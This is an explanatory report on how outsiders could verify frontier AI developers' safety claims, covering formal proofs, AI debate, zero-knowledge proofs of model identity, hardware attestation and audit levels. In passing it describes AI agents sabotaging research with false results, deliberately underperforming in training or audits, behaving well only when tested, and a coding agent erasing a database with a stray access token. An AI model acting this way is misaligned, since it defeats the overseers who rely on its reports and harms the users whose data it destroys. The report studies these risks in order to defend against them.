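The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research funder. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

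ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI because he expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

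The programme has produced mathematical theory and models of real processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects, some of them finished. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. ARIA describes no result that certifies a deployed AI system as safe.

ARIA is now funding teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack the software. The latest applicants are due to hear the outcome on 30 November 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI, so the change is not evidence that the original design is impossible. But the programme now concentrates on software, where Dickson also expected formal verification to remain useful.

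### Compact proofs from interpretability

A verifier without a world model could still ask for a guarantee about the AI model itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network produces its answers. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described an automated method that turned a network trained to add numbers into a Python program that did the same thing, and proved the program correct for all numbers. A developer can then use the program instead of the network. Tegmark called this a toy example, and nobody knows how to turn a frontier model into a readable program.

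In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) keep the network and use an explanation of how it works to shorten a proof of its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with only about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the model works. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the numbers that get the most attention.

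The proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a general argument that the result is never higher than the true accuracy. The verifier checks the argument and reruns the calculation. The table shows the average results for four of the 102 types of proof that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
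| Analyse the model's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use a similar explanation, with cruder limits on the unexplained parts | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Analysing the parts separately takes about four million times less computation and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof has to cover the worst way the unexplained parts could combine. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each change a result by up to 0.01. If they are unrelated, they will typically change it by about 0.1 in total, but a proof has to cover a change of 1. This problem gets worse as models grow.

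Wu and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to other small networks, with one hidden layer, that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to test explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof or a better guarantee.

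These guarantees are also weak safety evidence because they concern average accuracy on a stated distribution of inputs, which customers' inputs may not resemble. A model guaranteed to be 95 per cent accurate could still fail on all the inputs that matter most, if those make up less than 5 per cent of the total.

Extending the method to frontier models would require a nearly complete explanation of how they work. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from seeking one. The team had found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough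 to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, explanations of large models may improve quickly, but a compact proof also needs a limit on the combined effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

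### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a California nonprofit, wants to avoid these worst-case assumptions. Its heuristic arguments estimate a quantity without proving a limit on it. They treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, a basic rule that ARC set out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal conditions occur together, and each occurs on one input in 1,000. With no other information, a verifier would estimate that the model misbehaves on one input in a million. If someone then shows that the second condition occurs in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the estimate rises to one in 10,000. The verifier can check the arithmetic and this connection between the conditions, but must assume that nobody has missed or concealed another important connection.

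In return, the method could address failures too rare to appear in tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested related methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The goal was to estimate how often a model would produce a particular word or word fragment when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so most of these outputs would probably never appear in a random sample of that size.

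One group of methods extrapolated from the model's internal values, which is closer to ARC's idea. The other searched for inputs that produced the rare output and corrected for having searched. Both did better than random sampling, and the search methods did best. Neither gives a guaranteed limit on the rare output's probability, and both require an exact description of the inputs, which a developer does not have for customers' real requests.

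### Models that prove their own answers

A model could instead prove that each of its answers is correct, without any claim being made about the model as a whole. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest whole number that divides both).

The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Along with this answer, the model has to supply two multipliers, such as −1 and 3, which give −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, whichever model produced it.

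The model had about 6 million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000. With the best training method, it gave a correct answer and a valid proof 96 per cent of the time. An ordinary model of the same size gave the correct answer 99.8 per cent of the time but gave no proof. The general method lets the verifier ask the model a series of questions before deciding, which can make proofs possible for harder problems.

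The verifier must still assume that its definition of a correct answer is right, and safe advice has no exact definition the way a divisor does. Where an exact definition exists, much larger answers can include their own proofs, as Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem did.

### Debate between AI systems

Debate is meant for questions that have no formal definition or are too complicated for a person to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems by having them argue for opposite answers and try to persuade a judge, who is a person or a weaker model.

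Suppose one system claims that a change of 100,000 lines to a program deletes no production data. If the claim is false, the system's opponent can point to the half of the change that contains the fault, then to half of that, and so on. After 17 rounds, the judge has only one line to read, but must assume that the opponent can find the fault and will reveal it.

A dishonest system might, however, offer an argument with thousands of steps, one of which is wrong, when neither side can find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which an honest system can win without much more computation than its opponent. Their proof assumes that small errors in estimating individual steps do not change the overall answer much.

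AISI has worked out how debate could support a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
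3. The agent will not become much less honest during use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A verifier could check the first claim against debate results, but a model that deliberately avoids some strategies during training may appear to have reached its limit when it has not. The second claim depends on solving open theoretical problems. To support the third, the developer would keep training the agent while it works. The sketch lists the research needed to make these claims convincing, and does not argue that any existing system is safe.

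Experiments have mostly tested whether debate helps judges. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Model judges answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 48 per cent without a debate, and human judges answered 88 per cent correctly, compared with 60 per cent. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks and found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people assess disputed claims about COVID-19 and found that two opposing AI advisers improved their accuracy more than a single adviser did.

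In these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers, so they could measure how often the judges were wrong. They did not test whether training by debate makes a model honest when nobody can check its answer. The fourth claim also limits where the AISI argument applies. Sabotaging a research project may take many false results, so occasional dishonesty might do little damage, but a single dishonest answer from the coding agent about a stray token could lead to the loss of the database.

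## Cryptographic evidence of which model was tested and run

Test logs, proofs and reviewers' findings concern one particular model, and they lose most of their value if customers get another. The developer of the coding agent could run its 1,000 staging tasks on an expensive, careful model and sell a cheaper one under the same name. It could also retrain the agent after the trial without meaning to deceive anyone. Customers would find either change hard to notice, because a cheaper model's replies can look just as competent. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the company serves the model they tested.

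### Fingerprints of a model

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, which works like a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash.

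The developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights before the trial without revealing the weights. This is called a commitment. If an inspector later hashes the file on the developer's servers and gets a different result, the file has changed. To cheat, the developer would need two models with the same hash, one to test and one to sell. The best general method known for finding two such files takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 11 billion years at a billion trillion attempts a second.

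The developer can commit to its log in the same way. It hashes each of the 1,000 entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. It publishes that hash. It can later show that an entry belongs to the log by supplying only that entry and about ten of the intermediate hashes. The verifier can pick 60 entries at random and have someone repeat those tasks on the committed model. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the log, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including a false entry.

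A commitment cannot show that the log includes every run. It also doesn't stop a developer from publishing hashes for 20 versions of the agent and naming the best one afterwards, so the verifier should insist on a single hash before the trial starts.

The commitment must cover an agent's written instructions, its tools and any filters around it as well as its weights, because all of these affect its behaviour. If the developer deletes an instruction never to use other people's access tokens, the hash of the weights stays the same. Any change to the weights alters their hash, whether the change is harmless or dangerous. Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed file needs its own commitment and tests.

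All this helps only if someone can inspect the file the developer runs. A developer that refuses to give anyone access to its servers needs another way to show that its system's replies come from the model with the published hash.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof can make that connection without revealing the weights. The classic example is about colouring a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose a graph has 20 lines, and the developer wants to show that it has a valid colouring but keep the colouring secret. The two parties repeat these steps many times:

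1. The developer shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red points might become blue, all the blue ones green and all the green ones red.
2. For each point, it hashes the colour together with a new random number, and sends the verifier all the hashes.
3. The verifier chooses one of the 20 lines.
4. The developer reveals the colours and random numbers for the two points on that line.
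5. The verifier recomputes the two hashes and checks that the colours differ.

A developer with a valid colouring passes every time. If the developer doesn't have one, at least one line joins two points of the same colour, so each round has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the fraud, and the chance of passing 400 rounds is at most about one in 800 million. The hashes stop the developer from changing a colour after learning which line the verifier has chosen. Because of the random numbers, the verifier can't find the colours by hashing the words "red", "blue" and "green" and looking for matches.

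In each round the verifier sees only two different colours in random order. It could have made up such a pair itself, so it learns nothing about the colouring. It can't combine what it sees in different rounds, because the developer shuffles the colours each time.

This matters for safety cases because three-colouring is NP-complete. If a program can check the certificate for a statement reasonably quickly, a developer can translate the statement into a colouring puzzle that has a solution exactly when a valid certificate exists. The developer could then prove that it has a machine-checkable proof about a program it wants to keep secret, provided it has committed to the program. A verifier can therefore sometimes check a claim without the developer disclosing everything behind it.

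The method cannot replace disclosure for most of a safety case. No program can check an engineer's judgement that 1,000 staging tasks resemble customers' work, so there is no certificate for the method to translate. A reader would also have to see much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment, because it needs interpretation.

### Proving a model's reply

For a language model, the statement to prove is roughly "I have weights with this hash, and running them on this prompt gives this reply". Translating billions of multiplications into a colouring puzzle would be too slow, so researchers use a more efficient proof called a zkSNARK. It is non-interactive, meaning the developer produces a single file that anyone can check later, and succinct, meaning the file is short and quick to check compared with the original computation.

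To remove the interaction, the developer uses a hash of its own messages to determine the choices that the verifier would have made. The developer cannot predict the hash, so it cannot prepare for those choices in advance. But it can now retry in private as often as it likes, so a one in 800 million chance of cheating successfully is no longer low enough. In the colouring example, about 1,730 rounds would reduce the chance on each attempt to one in 2¹²⁸.

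Proofs can be quick to check because a random test can catch almost any error in a long calculation. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 tables by the usual method takes 125 billion multiplications. To check a claimed product, a verifier can choose 5,000 random numbers, multiply the second table by them, and then multiply the first table by the result. The verifier then multiplies the claimed product by the same random numbers and checks that the two outcomes match. This takes 75 million multiplications in total, and a wrong product almost always fails if the random numbers come from a large enough range. Many proof systems apply similar tests to numbers that stay hidden behind a commitment.

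South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs for test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their system runs a model on a public set of inputs, proves each output, and packages the proofs as evidence that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score. They demonstrated it on a sample of real models, but the computation required varied with the model, and language models were much harder to handle.

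Later systems concentrated on speed. *zkGPT* could prove a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, 185 times faster than one 2024 system and 279 times faster than another. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted a DeepSeek model and produced proofs whose size stays constant. But in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models.

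### FlashProve

Nine months later the cost was far lower. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which Anthropic's researchers built with colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token (here a word or part of a word, not an access token), and the work of proving grows with the smaller number. Pogorelec gives these figures:

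| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres |
| Proving compared with running the model | 72 times the chip time, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested |
| Sending the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |

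The checker needs neither the weights nor a specialised chip. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, but only when it proves many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of about 17 tokens a second when FlashProve proves one request at a time.

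A company is unlikely to multiply its computing bill by 72 to prove every reply, but it could prove a sample. Suppose the coding agent answers a million requests a day, and the verifier picks 100 of them at random after the replies have gone out. The developer would not need to know in advance which replies to prove, because FlashProve makes its proofs afterwards. After three days the verifier would have 300 proofs, enough for 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of replies came from another model. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the agent. A developer that substituted the model for only a few customers could still escape detection unless those customers could demand their own proofs.

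FlashProve is not ready for this use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, while a coding agent may read many files before it issues a command. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that no laboratory, including Anthropic, plans to deploy it, and Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

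The proof must also cover the exact version of the model that the service runs. In the speed comparison, FlashProve used a version of Maverick with 4 bits per weight, whereas the ordinary server ran an 8-bit version. These are different files with different hashes, so a proof about one does not cover replies from the other. The proof must also fix the random numbers, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Nearly any model could produce nearly any reply with some tiny probability, so without fixed random numbers a developer could present a cheap model's reply as an unlikely one from the committed model.

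Verifiers would have to trust FlashProve's checking program. Claude helped build the system, and its choices can be hard to audit, so the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean. The release includes a slow checker in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it could not make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it might leak information about the weights into the proofs.

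A proof system that nobody can inspect gives a verifier much weaker evidence. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* discusses the company Attestable, which reported proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. As of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not rerun the benchmark, and the company had not declared which proof system it used, so nobody could review the system's soundness. A verifier should treat such an announcement as an unverified claim.

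### Proving a test score

If the developer knows the test questions beforehand, it can train the model on them, and even a valid proof of the score will then be weak evidence of how the model does on other questions. The verifier can prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the developer has committed to a model. It first publishes a hash of the questions, then waits for the commitment, and only then reveals them. The developer runs the committed model and proves its answers. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot adapt the model to the questions. The hash also prevents the verifier from switching to harder questions to make the model fail, a protection that matters most between rival states.

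The answers must also be marked. If a simple program can mark them, the developer can include the marking in the proof. If a person or another AI model marks them, the proof shows only which answers they marked.

Verifiers who have the weights can use methods that need less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact fingerprint of the values inside the network while it produces a reply. A checker then runs the same model and compares the resulting internal values with the fingerprint. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint changes only slightly when the values change slightly, so it can tolerate rounding differences between processors. It can reveal a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. An auditor inside the company could use this method, but a rival state that must not see the weights could not.

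### Hardware attestation and reproducible builds

Hardware attestation relies on a chip to report what it is running, and adds very little overhead. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When a server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash, so the developer cannot replay an old report. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the software also hashes the weights and loads only a file with the expected hash, the report identifies the model too.

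Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described a related use called confidential inference. Users' data stay encrypted except inside servers that can first prove they are trustworthy, and Anthropic could protect its model weights the same way.

The signed hash is useful only if the verifier knows which program it belongs to. A server runs a translated version of the source code, and someone could alter the program during translation. Lamb and Zacchiroli stress in *Reproducible Builds* that trusting source code is not the same as trusting the program a vendor distributes. A build is reproducible if anyone who translates the same source code gets exactly the same bytes. People can then rebuild a program and compare the result with the copy they received, as *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) explains. A project has worked on making builds reproducible since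 2013. This is harder than it sounds because a different translation tool, or a date stamped into the file, can change the bytes.

The developer could publish the source code of its server program and of the small program that blocks stray access tokens. Engineers from several countries could each build both programs and compare their hashes with those in the chip's report. None would have to trust the others, since anyone who got a different result could show it to everyone.

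Nobody can check the weights themselves by rebuilding them. That would mean training the model again, at the full original cost and with access to all the data, and rounding would probably still make the two runs differ.

Attestation's main weakness is that the developer owns the machines. Someone with enough skill, time and equipment may be able to extract a key from a chip and sign false reports with it. According to noze, the manufacturer's declared protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This may be acceptable to a customer worried about outside hackers, but a verifier who suspects the developer needs protection against people with physical access to the chips. Faults in a chip's design or internal software can also expose keys. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, which a state is unlikely to do if the manufacturer is subject to a rival's laws. Zero-knowledge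 proofs avoid all of these problems, because controlling the hardware doesn't make a false proof any easier to produce.

### Proof of training

A commitment identifies a model but does not show its history, such as whether the developer trained the coding agent on tasks like those in the trial. Proof-of-training schemes are meant to show that particular weights came from a particular training procedure and dataset.

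In one approach, the developer commits to its training data, its random numbers and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results agree. This works well against a large fraud but poorly against a small one. If the developer used secret data in ten of 1,000 intervals, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If the developer used secret data in only one interval, the verifier would have to repeat 950 for the same chance. A fraud that small could still matter, because a short burst of training may be enough to teach a model to recognise a test.

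The comparison must also allow for rounding, which could let a dishonest developer hide small changes. Researchers have found ways to forge convincing records for some of these schemes without doing the training the records describe. The verifier also needs the data and the saved copies, which a company would seldom give to a regulator and never to a rival state.

A zero-knowledge proof would keep them private, but existing systems mostly cover running a model or making limited adjustments to one. Proving a full training run would take far more computation. If the overhead were 72 times, as it is for replies in FlashProve, proving a three-month run would occupy the same chips for 18 years. Even a perfect proof would cover only the run the developer declared, so it could not rule out a second model trained secretly elsewhere.

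### An authentic model can still be unsafe

All these methods help a verifier decide whether the evidence is real, but they do not establish that it supports the claim or that the claim is the right one. When the PocketOS agent found a stray access token and used it to erase the database, a flawless proof of every reply would have confirmed only that the replies came from the advertised model.

Cryptographic checks also don't rule out evaluation awareness. They will detect if a developer swaps models between testing and release, but a single model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere has the same hash throughout.

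### Cryptographic assumptions

Nobody has proved that finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash is hard. People rely on SHA-256 because many experts have tried to break it and failed. The same is true of most cryptography, and AI has begun to find attacks that experts missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

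On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They do not name the algorithms, publish their methods, or mention hash functions, zero-knowledge proofs or attestation.

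The statement is mildly reassuring about FlashProve. According to Razzaq, FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions, which Anthropic says makes them secure against quantum computers. One of NIST's post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, so a severe weakness in those functions would probably affect it. But that scheme can remain secure even if someone learns to find two inputs with the same hash, which is what a dishonest developer would need to do to swap models. Many other zkSNARKs, and the signatures in many attestation systems, rely on elliptic curves, an older kind of mathematics that the post-quantum standards avoid. The statement does not establish whether the weaknesses affect these proofs and signatures.

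A commitment made before anyone could break the hash function keeps much of its value afterwards. A developer that learns to create two files with the same hash would still have to find a different file that matches a hash it had already published, which is usually much harder. The verifier needs to know when the developer produced a proof or attestation, because one that nobody could have forged in 2026 might be easy to forge later.

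Anthropic and OpenAI are developers whose safety claims others must judge. They have told the US government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the details, so a verifier in another country may not know which algorithms a developer could defeat. The verifier can reduce this risk with little extra work by requiring two hashes of every file, from functions with different designs. The developer could then swap the model unnoticed only with a second file that matches both hashes.

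## How much checking present rules and proposals require

A regulator could ask the developer of the coding agent for almost anything from a signed letter to a cryptographic proof of every reply. More checking gives more confidence, but it costs more, takes longer and exposes more of the developer's secrets. Financial auditors therefore state an assurance level, usually "limited" or "reasonable", which grades the confidence in their conclusion based on their access and checking.

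In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four such grades for audits of frontier AI companies. Several of these researchers work for METR and other organisations that review AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. Their scheme is nonetheless the most detailed attempt to specify how much evidence each purpose requires.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

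| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | Ready (as estimated in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an ordinary interface; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
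| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; training data; records of computing use; any decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and the company's buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates, and their dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

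At AAL-1, an auditor of the coding agent would run its own tests, spend a short time trying to make the agent use a stray token, and interview a few key employees. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's 1,000 staging tasks, test the agent with its safeguards removed, and look for signs that the agent deliberately underperforms. It would also read records of past release decisions and ask staff whether the developer had followed its own policy.

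At AAL-3, automated monitoring would track the agent's behaviour for years, and the auditor would watch major decisions as the company made them. The auditor's certificate would lapse if the agent changed materially. At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

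| Level | Can detect | Can miss | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; differences between documents and practice | Most of what the company tells it |
| AAL-2 | Negligence; test results chosen because they were favourable | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | That its samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it |
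| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring or chips | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography | That no such method or flaw defeats the checks |

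The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the developer's statements. For example, an auditor may need to confirm that customers get the same model it tested. At AAL-1 the auditor relies on the developer's representation that they do, and under ISA 580 this kind of statement is insufficient by itself. At AAL-2 the auditor compares statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models, and at AAL-4 it can use hardware attestation.

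The claim that no second, secret model exists is harder to check. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 has to accept it on trust. At AAL-3, the auditor can track what the company's chips did, a method called compute accounting. If the chips could have supplied 900,000 chip-days in a quarter and the declared projects account for 700,000, the company has to explain the other 200,000.

Even at AAL-4, where an auditor no longer needs to trust the company, it still needs to trust the cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December show that relying on it is a real risk.

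Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the danger the company poses, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The developer might sell a well-controlled coding agent while its own engineers use a version with much broader permissions. It might give the agent a new tool a week after the audit. Two agents that are each safe alone might together delete a database if one has an access token that permits deletion and carries out the other's requests. A thief who copies the weights can run the agent without the safeguards the auditor approved.

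Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and confidential records, but did not include access to the unreleased models. A very sceptical verifier with much at stake, such as a rival state, could not rely even on AAL-3. Nobody has yet measured whether audits at one level catch more faults than audits at the level below.

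### What current rules require

Existing rules do not use these levels. The rules differ in whether the verifier receives an assertion, an argument, or evidence that someone outside the company can check.

| Rule | Legal force | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | An argument, with summaries of the evidence |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | An argument, and evidence that an outside auditor checks every year |
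| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | An argument, and evidence that outside evaluators check if the company can find qualified ones |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Evidence for a hired auditor, whose findings go to the company's board; for everyone else, possibly only the company's word |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The report defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws while legislators know too little to prescribe methods but cannot safely wait.

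The law does not require an outside audit, but it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is a weak deterrent by itself, since it would take $2 billion to deter the developer in the earlier example about lying. Brundage and colleagues also point out that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, so a company generally has to have a safety policy but not necessarily a good one.

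New York's law follows the Californian model. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. Someone outside the company will therefore see evidence that the public does not. How much confidence the public should gain depends on the auditor's access, since audits at AAL-1 and AAL-3 could both be called independent. A yearly audit may also be out of date for much of the year. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they would add a review after every major release or serious incident.

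The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. This report is close to a safety case. Signatories must also obtain independent evaluations, including after release, unless they cannot find qualified assessors. That exception could matter a great deal while there are so few assessors. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues list Meta and the Chinese companies among those that had not.

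Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. Each company controls its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

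The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. Each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

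These deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company will hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the audit. The company also sets those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that the controls meet them even if the standards are too weak. A board that wants to avoid accidents may still learn a lot from such an audit, but a regulator or customer who hears only that it took place learns very little.

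### Who has to prove what

In the United States, Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
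- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, it required audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. That version also aimed to replace the patchwork of state rules, an aim that the revised bill has given up at least where state laws are stronger.

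Anthropic circulated a very different draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would revise the text.

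The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft both let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for frontier AI. A model whose safety is uncertain stays off the market if the developer bears the burden of proof, and goes on sale if the government bears it.

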